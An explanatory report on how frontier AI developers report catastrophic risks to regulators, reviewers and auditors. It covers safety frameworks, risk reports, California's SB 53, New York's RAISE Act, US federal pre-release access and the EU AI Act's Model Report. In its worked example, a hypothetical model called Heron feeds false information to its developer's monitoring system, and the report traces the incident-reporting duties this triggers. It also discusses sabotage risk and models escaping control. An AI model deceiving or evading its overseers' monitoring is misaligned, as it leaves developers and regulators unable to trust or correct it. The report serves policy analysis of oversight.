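# Reporting frontier AI risk assessments to regulators, internal reviewers, red teams and auditors

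## What frontier AI risk reporting is and where it came from

In frontier AI risk reporting, companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, explain in writing how those models could cause severe harm, what the companies have done to prevent it, and why they decided to train, use or release the models anyway. Such harm could come from a biological weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure. The practice is new, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first policy on these risks in September 2023 and introduced its Risk Report only in February 2026.

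### Why anyone needs the reports

The company that trains a model (the developer) knows the most about it and gains from releasing it. The people who would suffer if the model helped someone build a weapon see only what the developer chooses to disclose. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe a structural conflict of interest: a firm competes on capability, speed and market position while also deciding whether its own system is too risky to release, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their work or sign off early. Even when everyone acts in good faith, close-knit teams can talk themselves out of their doubts, and developers cannot foresee every use that outsiders will find for a model.

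Companies' disclosures fit the incentive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on how much they disclose. Companies scored 32% on the questions about risk and higher on those about capabilities, where good results help to sell the product. They tended to list the kinds of safeguards they use but leave out evidence that the safeguards work.

The gap is wider for models that stay inside the company. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a regulator has no independent way to learn which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. A legal power to demand documents is of limited help, because the regulator has to know that the law covers a company before sending it a demand.

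Frontier AI risks have come to be reported in several documents for different kinds of reader, rather than in one full public report. A precise account of how a model could help someone make a pathogen would itself be useful to that person, so developers already withhold such details. Other details are trade secrets, and much of the rest means little to readers without training.

### From threat model to decision

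Imagine a developer that has trained a model called Heron and wants to sell access to it. Its staff begin with a threat model, a specific account of how harm could come about. For Heron it might be this: someone with an undergraduate science degree wants to grow and spread a dangerous pathogen, and Heron talks that person through the steps that would otherwise have defeated them. From this account the staff derive a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the story becomes realistic and stronger protection is due. Google DeepMind works in this order, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows. The company traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then sets its thresholds at the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow one. (METR is a research organisation that measures what AI models can do.)

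Evaluators then test Heron, perhaps by asking it expert-written questions or by running an "uplift" trial, which compares novices who have the model with novices who do not. Suppose the novices with Heron do much better, and the developer concludes that Heron has crossed the threshold. As safeguards, the developer adds a filter on dangerous answers and checks on who may use Heron without the filter. It also adds protection against theft of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could use them to run Heron without the filter.

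A patient attacker may still get past the filter, and a well-funded one may still steal the weights. The danger that remains is called residual risk, and someone with authority has to decide whether Heron's benefits justify it. The risk report records the whole chain, including that decision.

An error early in a risk assessment carries through to its conclusions. In October 2024, reviewing the first year of its policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought a serious underestimate was unlikely. But if Heron's testers had left out these techniques, Heron might have scored below the threshold, and the developer would have had no reason to build the filter. Readers cannot catch this kind of mistake from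 the score alone, so the report also has to give the test conditions.

### The documents

The developer's safety framework comes before Heron. It is a standing policy on how the company assesses severe risks and what it will do about them, so it would contain the pathogen threshold but would not mention Heron. METR introduced the idea in 2023 and by December 2025 counted twelve companies with a published framework.

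When Heron goes on sale, the developer publishes a system card, which describes that one model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. A card can include Heron's score and the filter's success rate but omit how much danger remains and why the company accepted it.

The risk report addresses those two questions. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes one every three to six months, whether or not it has just released a model. Each report covers all the company's public models together, plus internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those covered in earlier reports. A report on Heron might therefore also cover a stronger, unreleased successor that has no system card. Much of the content overlaps with system cards, but the risk report adds an argument about how the threats, evidence and safeguards fit together, how much absolute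 risk remains, and whether the benefits justify it.

An external review is an outside expert's written judgement of that argument, made with access to more than the public version. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk of Anthropic's deployed models taking harmful actions of their own that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They judged it "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released the pilot together with an internal review and an independent one by METR. The following year, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's reviewers, who had seen non-public material, concluded in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim, which does not necessarily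 mean they thought the risk was high.

An audit involves checking facts and practices as well as reasoning. Brundage and colleagues define it as rigorous third-party work that verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards, both with deep access to non-public information. Heron's external reviewer would ask whether the trial with novices supports the developer's conclusion. Heron's auditor would also check the logs to see whether the filter was running on the dates the developer gave. Alongside external review, Anthropic's policy provides for a narrower check, in which a third party assesses roughly once a year whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. That check doesn't establish whether the company's risk argument is good.

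### Who reads them

Heron's file would have at least seven kinds of reader, each with a different use for it:

- A regulator needs it to judge whether the developer has met its legal duties and what to ask for next.
- The internal review board, made up of staff who did not write the report, needs it to find the holes before anyone approves a decision.
- The company board needs it to hold the executives to account for the risk they accepted.
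- A red team, whose job is to attack the model and its safeguards, needs it to learn which protections the safety case depends on.
- An auditor needs it for claims exact enough to check against records.
- Staff need it to compare the official account with what they see at work, and to object if the two differ.
- The public needs it to judge a risk that it bears and did not choose.

### The White House commitments of 2023

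In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, accepted eight voluntary commitments in Washington. These included the first agreed promise to report publicly on frontier models. In September, the White House announced that eight more companies had joined, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere.

Three of the eight commitments concern reporting. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models before major public releases, looking at biological and cyber risks and at whether a model could copy itself. They promised to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities with each other and with governments. They also promised a public report on every significant new release, covering the safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. They could leave out results on dangerous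 capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

In the July text, which OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces, commitments that mention particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead set the threshold at each company's own most advanced model, presumably because several of the newcomers were far behind the industry's frontier. Both versions were to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

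The promised report is recognisably a system card. Neither version specified a level of danger at which a company would withhold a model, or called for a report on a model the company never released.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments addressed both gaps, at least on paper, by announcing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen organisations signed at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported in February 2025 that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai were joining, bringing the total to twenty. Each organisation was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

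The text, which AGORA's policy archive holds as an unofficial copy titled *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs. Under the first, companies assess risk across a model's whole life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Under the second, each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable", and monitors how close its models are to them. It explains how it chose the thresholds and gives specific examples of intolerable situations. Trusted actors, including the company's home government where appropriate, help define the thresholds. A company may base them on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, so long as it is possible to tell whether a model has breached them.

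Under Paragraph IV, a company may continue developing or deploying a model only if it assesses that the residual risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme case, where no mitigation can keep the risk that low, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The company both sets the threshold and makes the assessment.

Under paragraph VII, which covers transparency, companies should tell the public how they are carrying all this out, with two exceptions. They may withhold information that would increase risk, and sensitive commercial information whose exposure would be out of proportion to the benefit to society. The text appoints nobody to judge that proportion, so the company decides. Companies should still share what they withhold, in more detail, with trusted actors, again "as appropriate". These include the government of the country where the company has its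 headquarters, or a body which that government appoints. The text names no other government, although the people at risk may live anywhere.

It gives outsiders a small role. Companies promise to take external evaluations into account as appropriate and, under paragraph VIII, to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it. A company could therefore meet paragraph VIII by stating that it involves none of them.

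*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies it lists, had not published the framework they had promised. METR compared the twelve existing frameworks and found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. A framework without capability thresholds does not necessarily break the promise, since the Seoul text allows other kinds of threshold, but a framework with no conditions for stopping is harder to excuse.

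A company can also change a voluntary commitment after making it. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing its own models' risk to acceptable levels regardless of what its competitors did. The 2026 version turns the most demanding standards into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to meeting alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Under the Seoul text, a company may change its approach if it publishes its reasons, as Anthropic did. It is debatable whether the new policy still honours paragraph IV. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider a pause even where the policy does not require one.

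### What became law

Much of the Seoul text has since become law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026 and found four duties in all of them: adopt a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess the risks and mitigate them. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that follow this pattern. The European Union's AI Act requires risk assessment and mitigation for the most capable models, and a voluntary Code of Practice provides the detail. Legislators also added a duty to report serious incidents to the authorities, which is not in the Seoul text. They differed on outside checks, and only Illinois among the three states made them mandatory.

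The state laws do not include the promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. An early version of New York's act contained such a duty, but legislators removed it. CSIS gives the example of Mythos, a model that Anthropic restricted to vetted organisations in April 2026 because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities. The restriction was consistent with the Seoul commitments, but CSIS notes that no authority could have compelled it. That June, the US government used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from Mythos and a related model, Fable, but the directive did not create a general duty to withhold a model whose risks exceed its developer's own threshold.

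## Reports required in the United States

Developers in the United States owe written reports mainly to California, whose SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York, whose RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The federal government has instead sought early access to models, under a framework it refuses to publish. An Illinois law and a voluntary White House accord of September 2026 call for outside audits, which are separate from these reports.

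### Which developers the state laws cover

SB 53, whose text is reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards this total, so a model that starts below the threshold can cross it when its developer trains it further. The law also applies to a company as soon as it begins training a model for which it intends to use that much computing power.

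A frontier developer's obligations depend on its revenue. If the developer and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must meet all the requirements described below. A smaller frontier developer must publish some basic facts when it releases a model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about risk. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company that passes $500 million during 2026 becomes a large frontier developer in January 2027.

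SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaping the control of its developer or user; or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A model that helps a human hacker who directs the attack throughout therefore seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage the hacker does.

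### The framework and the release report

SB 53 requires a large developer to write a safety framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the company's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased weights, and the risks of using models internally, such as a model getting around the company's oversight. The company decides what to say on each subject and sets its own thresholds. It must review the framework at least once a year, and publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of making a material change.

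The second public document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps it took to satisfy its framework. A developer can meet these requirements with a system card that contains all this information. The state therefore gets a summary of the assessment at release, but not the connected argument about residual risk that a full risk report contains.

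SB 53 does not require developers to hire outside evaluators. A developer's framework must describe its approach to using them, and its transparency report must state the extent of their involvement, which could apparently be none.

As used here, a developer "deploys" a model when it lets outsiders use, alter or copy it, or build it into other software. Giving someone access mainly to help develop or evaluate the model does not count, and neither does use by the company's own staff. A company can therefore run a model internally for months, and give it to testers, without having to tell the public anything about that model.

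The developer may redact the published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The statute does not assign anyone to approve redactions beforehand.

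### Internal use and incidents

California requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary every three months of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A developer may choose another "reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request, and within the office only staff with a specific need may see them.

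The agency also receives reports of critical safety incidents, which SB 53 limits to four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the company's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

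A developer must report an incident to the agency within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Smaller frontier developers have the same deadlines. From January 2027, the agency will publish anonymised, aggregate information about incidents each year.

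The injury requirement leaves large gaps. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until somebody was hurt. The developer also would not have to report a model that escaped its control and hurt nobody, unless the model had also deceived the developer in the way the fourth item describes.

### False statements, employees and penalties

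Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about the catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it follows its framework. These bans do not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest and reasonable forecast would not break the law just because it proved wrong.

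California gives special protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe there is a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, their employer may not prevent them from reporting it to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employer also may not retaliate against them for reporting it. If an employee shows in court that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Other staff rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

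Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anyone who uses it gets monthly updates on the investigation. The company's officers and directors see the disclosures every quarter, except for any who are accused in them.

Only the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large developers, although smaller ones must file some of the same reports. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden statement, does not report an incident or fails to follow its own framework. The last of these lets the state enforce promises that companies wrote themselves, and outsiders can look for a breach by comparing a company's framework with its system card.

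### What New York adds

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Much of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's law almost word for word. It has the same computing and revenue thresholds, definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, ten subjects for the framework, and rules on redaction and false statements. It covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state.

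The incident deadline is much shorter. A developer has 72 hours to report after determining that an incident has occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Without the second trigger, a company could postpone the deadline by prolonging its investigation. The 24-hour rule for emergencies is the same as California's.

Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office has more authority than its Californian counterpart. A developer needs the office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries on a different schedule. The office can also make rules, and the act lists further reporting requirements it may consider, such as information after an incident or copies of the frameworks.

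New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement, which California does not. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement. The statement identifies the company, its addresses, its main owners and three contacts, and the company must renew it every two years or when ownership of the model or other material facts change. Filers share the cost of running the scheme, and the office publishes a list of them. The statement contains little information about risk, but it gives the regulator people to contact.

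The amended RAISE Act sets maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the maximums before amendment as $10 million and $30 million. The firm also notes that New York has no whistleblower protections comparable to those in SB 53.

The table sets out what a large developer owes under the two laws.

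| Document | Recipient | Deadline | Public or confidential | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public, on the company's website | Review at least yearly; publish material changes within 30 days | Public, with permitted redactions | California: $1m per violation. New York: $1m, then $3m for each later violation |
| Transparency report | Public, on the company's website | Before or at deployment of a new or substantially modified model | Public, with permitted redactions | As above |
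| Summary of internal-use risk assessments | California: Office of Emergency Services. New York: office in the Department of Financial Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule; New York must agree to the alternative | Confidential | As above |
| Critical safety incident report | The same two offices | California: 15 days from discovery. New York: 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | Exempt from public-records requests; states publish anonymised totals | As above |
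| Warning of imminent death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours from discovering the danger | No specific rule | As above |
| Disclosure statement (New York only) | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Before developing, deploying or operating a model there; renew every two years or on material change | Office publishes the list of filers | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid fees |

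### Federal access before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency uses this process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials had the same 60 days to set up a voluntary framework for dealing with the companies that make such models. The order's section on model access does not mention biological weapons.

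A developer can use the framework to ask whether a model still in development is likely to be covered. It can also give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", organisations that get early access to strengthen critical systems, and can choose those partners with officials. Under the order, this period comes before the release to trusted partners, which may be earlier than the public release. Many summaries, including one by the law firm King & Spalding, instead describe it as up to 30 days before public release.

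The order does not formally require companies to hand over anything. Those that take part provide access to a model, subject to rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The order does not call for a risk report, evaluation results or a safety framework, although the unpublished arrangements may call for more.

Most of what outsiders know about those arrangements comes from unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal's Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the arrangements cover closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability and exempt American models whose weights anyone can download. Ramkumar's sources thought OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while Meta and SpaceX might not. They also expected companies and officials to disagree about what "state-of-the-art"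 means.

The White House announced in August that the framework was finished but declined to describe its contents. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and policymakers had expected to see details, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A White House official told Axios that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Leading companies reviewed the text at a meeting on 4 August. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry still did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. A smaller developer in that position cannot tell from public documents whether the government expects to hear from it.

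Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It wanted the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

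Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's refusal letter of 30 October and the list of records that came with it. The government withheld all 60 pages of the 30 records. One is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government cited as its record on legal authority. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The government argued that it had drawn those names from the companies' confidential customer lists. It also cited national security as a reason to withhold the framework itself, less than three months after an official had implied that the text was unclassified.

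### The dispute over licensing

The order expressly rules out using its access provisions to create a mandatory licence or preclearance for AI models. Ten days after the president signed it, the Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and on Fable, which the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes as the public version of Mythos. The controls banned only foreign users, but in practice everyone lost access to the models. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned. The voluntary framework did not yet exist, so Anthropic could not have followed or refused it.

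Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-intelligence firm RANE, notes that the company also said such a process should not become the long-term default. The general launch followed on 9 July.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that these steps amount to a licensing regime that is voluntary in name only. It argues that OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic and would have been unwise to refuse. The think tank leans left, but the same charge has come from the right. When the president signed the order, a writer for the Foundation for American Innovation predicted that it would work as an involuntary preapproval system,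 and by late June he or she considered the prediction correct (*What Should Be Done*, 2026). Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, especially if a safety problem came up afterwards.

The administration rejects this description, and a White House official told CNBC that it does not approve private companies' AI releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A legal argument also supports its position. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that mandatory licensing would need authority from Congress and that the order relies on no such statute, so courts would quickly block an attempt to impose it.

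That argument is less reassuring than it seems, because a court has nothing to block if a company agrees to a request, and the action against Anthropic used export controls, a power separate from the order. Still, the only public evidence is one forced withdrawal and one delay on request. Outsiders don't know what would happen if a company declined to take part and released a model anyway. "De facto licensing" is a fair description of what the biggest developers experienced in June and July, but an ordinary licence comes with a published standard and a way to appeal, and neither is visible here.

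Several of the critics accept that the government needs some power to stop a dangerous release. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to provide a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, calls the June intervention arbitrary but agrees with Anthropic that government should be able to block unsafe deployments. In October, Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center's article, was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

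### Heron, from March to June

Suppose Heron's developer had revenues of $2 billion in 2026 and works in both states. It trains Heron with more than 10²⁶ operations. It has already published its framework on its website and filed its New York disclosure statement.

On 1 March 2027, engineers start using Heron to write code. The company does not have to publish a transparency report, because it has not deployed the model. It must still follow whatever its framework prescribes for reviewing risks before extensive internal use. It sent its last quarterly summaries to both states on 15 February, so the next are due on 15 May. By then, engineers may have been using Heron for two and a half months without either regulator knowing about it.

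On 10 March, staff establish that Heron has been feeding false information to the company's monitoring system, outside any test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The company must report this to New York within 72 hours, by 13 March, and to California by 25 March. If staff had had good reason to believe this on 8 March, even without establishing it, New York's deadline would have been 11 March.

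The developer fixes the problem and gives an outside evaluator access to Heron in April, which still does not count as deployment. It plans to give a few banks and software firms access on 1 June, so that they can find weaknesses in their own systems, and to release the model to the public on 15 June. If Heron is good enough at hacking to be a covered model, the full 30 days of federal access would start on 2 May.

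The transparency report is due by 1 June because the banks' early access to Heron counts as a deployment under the state laws, even though the public launch is two weeks away. The report has to summarise the risk assessments and describe the evaluator's part in them. It does not have to mention what happened in March, unless leaving it out would make the company's account of the risk misleading.

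Suppose that on 20 May the company raised the capability threshold that Heron would otherwise have crossed. It has until 19 June to publish the new framework and explain the change. The public could apparently be using Heron for four days before they could read the rule under which the company released it.

If the developer forgot to submit the summary due on 15 May, each state could seek up to $1 million, and New York could seek up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

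### Are the laws too weak?

Those penalties are small for companies of this size. A million dollars is at most 0.2% of a "large" developer's annual revenue. An earlier version of SB 53 set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. Legislators also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and dropped assessments of internal models from the public disclosures. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

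A more serious weakness is that the states depend on what the company decides to assess and report. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power of its own to enter a company, interview staff or inspect logs. After a series of failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, argued that voluntary reports had proved insufficient. Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting backed by power to investigate, and for more visibility into internal deployment. The states now have mandatory incident reporting, within the narrow definition of an incident, but a quarterly summary gives only limited visibility into internal deployment.

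Under these laws, a developer can no longer quietly ignore a framework it has published, and its staff in California have a protected way to report it if it does. This is a real improvement on the voluntary commitments, but it depends on frameworks being specific enough to violate, and a company that fears the penalty has a reason to write a vaguer one.

### Or do they duplicate each other?

In *Response to WH Executive Order*, the chief executive of the National Artificial Intelligence Association, an industry group, says he wants Congress to set one federal standard and end a "conflicting patchwork" of state laws. Wiley's lawyers describe New York's RAISE Act as another unique state standard, even after New York brought it closer to California's law.

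The public documents seem to require little duplicate work, since one framework and one system card can satisfy both California and New York. The quarterly summaries can also share most of their text. The disclosure statement adds paperwork about ownership and contacts. The two states' rules differ but do not conflict, because a company can obey both by following the stricter one. For example, a developer that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline.

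The complaint is stronger when applied to the future, because New York's office can add requirements and other states may choose different definitions or deadlines. Both laws partly address this by allowing the state to accept incident reporting under an equivalent federal rule instead of its own, though New York would still want a copy of the report. The June executive order does not require incident reporting, so it could not serve as that rule.

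## The report owed to the European Union's AI Office

Most developers that offer the most capable models in the European Union have agreed to send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The report contains far more than California or New York requires. Since August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to demand documents, test models itself and impose fines.

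### The Act, the Code and the chapter

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly meaning that their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The company must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties took effect in August 2025, but Article 55 does not specify what evidence would satisfy the regulator.

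The voluntary Code of Practice supplies that detail. The Commission published it in July 2025 in three chapters, and only the Safety and Security chapter deals with systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out ten commitments for that chapter, including a safety framework, the Model Report and incident reports.

Article 55 binds a company whether or not it signs, and following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. Signing mainly makes compliance easier to show, and a signatory can withdraw at any time. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement against companies that follow the Code will focus on whether they keep to it. Other companies must still report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. They may also face more requests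 for information and model access. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list.

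Many of the 21 probably have no model that the chapter covers. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had drafted the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and wanted the Commission to update the threshold or give companies a quick way to contest it.

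### What the Model Report contains

**Model description.** The company describes the model's design, training, capabilities and tendencies, and how it differs from the company's other models. It lists the versions in use or on sale. It also explains how people have used the model, including to build or oversee other models. Finally, it describes how the model is meant to behave, including the topics it should refuse and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user's first message).

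**Reasons for accepting the risk.** The company must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable. It uses criteria already set in its safety framework, normally measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It has to leave a safety margin because tests may underestimate a model and attackers may get round its safeguards. It also states the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. Heron's developer might argue that its filter keeps novices from getting help with a pathogen, and add that this argument would fail if somebody published a reliable way past the filter. The company also describes how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it. As under the Seoul commitments, the company chooses how much risk is acceptable, but here it must show its reasoning to a regulator.

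**Risk identification and analysis.** Every signatory must examine four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents;
- people losing control of a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company must also look for other risks, such as risks to fundamental rights, and decide whether they are systemic. For each systemic risk, the report gives an estimate of how likely and severe the harm is, though this can be as rough as "moderate". It also compares the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full ability. The company must include all the relevant test results and explain how it ran and scored the tests.

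It must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office wants them. A reader can use these to see whether a model scored badly because it lacked the ability, because it refused to answer, or because a tool broke. But if a software fault spoiled one run in ten, five random samples would include a spoiled run only about 41% of the time.

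**Safeguards.** The company lists its safeguards, explains why they should withstand deliberate attack and states their limitations. It also names the attackers it aims to keep away from the model's weights. These must include insiders and a criminal group roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The same part of the report outlines the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

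**Outside evaluations.** The company attaches any available reports by independent evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows, and explains why it chose the evaluators. If it used no independent evaluators, it has to justify that.

The last item, material changes, covers developments that alter the wider risk, such as a much more efficient training technique or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

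### When it is due

Samwald and colleagues tie most deadlines to a model's arrival on the EU market or to the company's own approval of a document.

| Event | What the AI Office receives | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Company approves a new or revised safety framework | Unredacted framework | Within five business days |
| Model goes on the EU market | Model Report | By that date, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
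| Company deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines its justification | Updated Model Report | Company finishes the update before releasing the change, and gives access within five business days of approving it |
| New evidence or an incident undermines the justification | Updated Model Report | Company updates it within a "reasonable" time, and gives access within five business days of approving it |
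| Model remains among the company's most capable on the market | Updated Model Report | At least every six months |

A company does not have to send the six-monthly update if the model's abilities and tendencies have not changed, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe" for every risk. The company can use the 15-day delay only if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith. The interim report must cover the reasons for accepting the risk and any material changes, so the office may receive the argument for release several weeks before the test results.

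If two of the banks that get early access to Heron on 1 June 2027 are in the EU, the Model Report would probably be due that day, because supplying a model commercially counts as placing it on the market even if nobody pays. With the full delay, it could arrive on 22 June, a week after the public launch. The developer might omit Heron's March deception of the monitoring system from its American transparency report, but that omission would be hard to defend in the Model Report, which has to describe the model's tendencies and the risk of losing control of it.

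Internal use is a weak point here too. The Act requires a company to notify the Commission when it knows it is developing a model of this class, and the Code calls for lighter tests throughout development. But the Model Report is due only when the model reaches the market. Heron's engineers would have been using the model for three months by then, and a model that never left the company might never have a Model Report of its own.

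### Independent evaluators and the two exceptions

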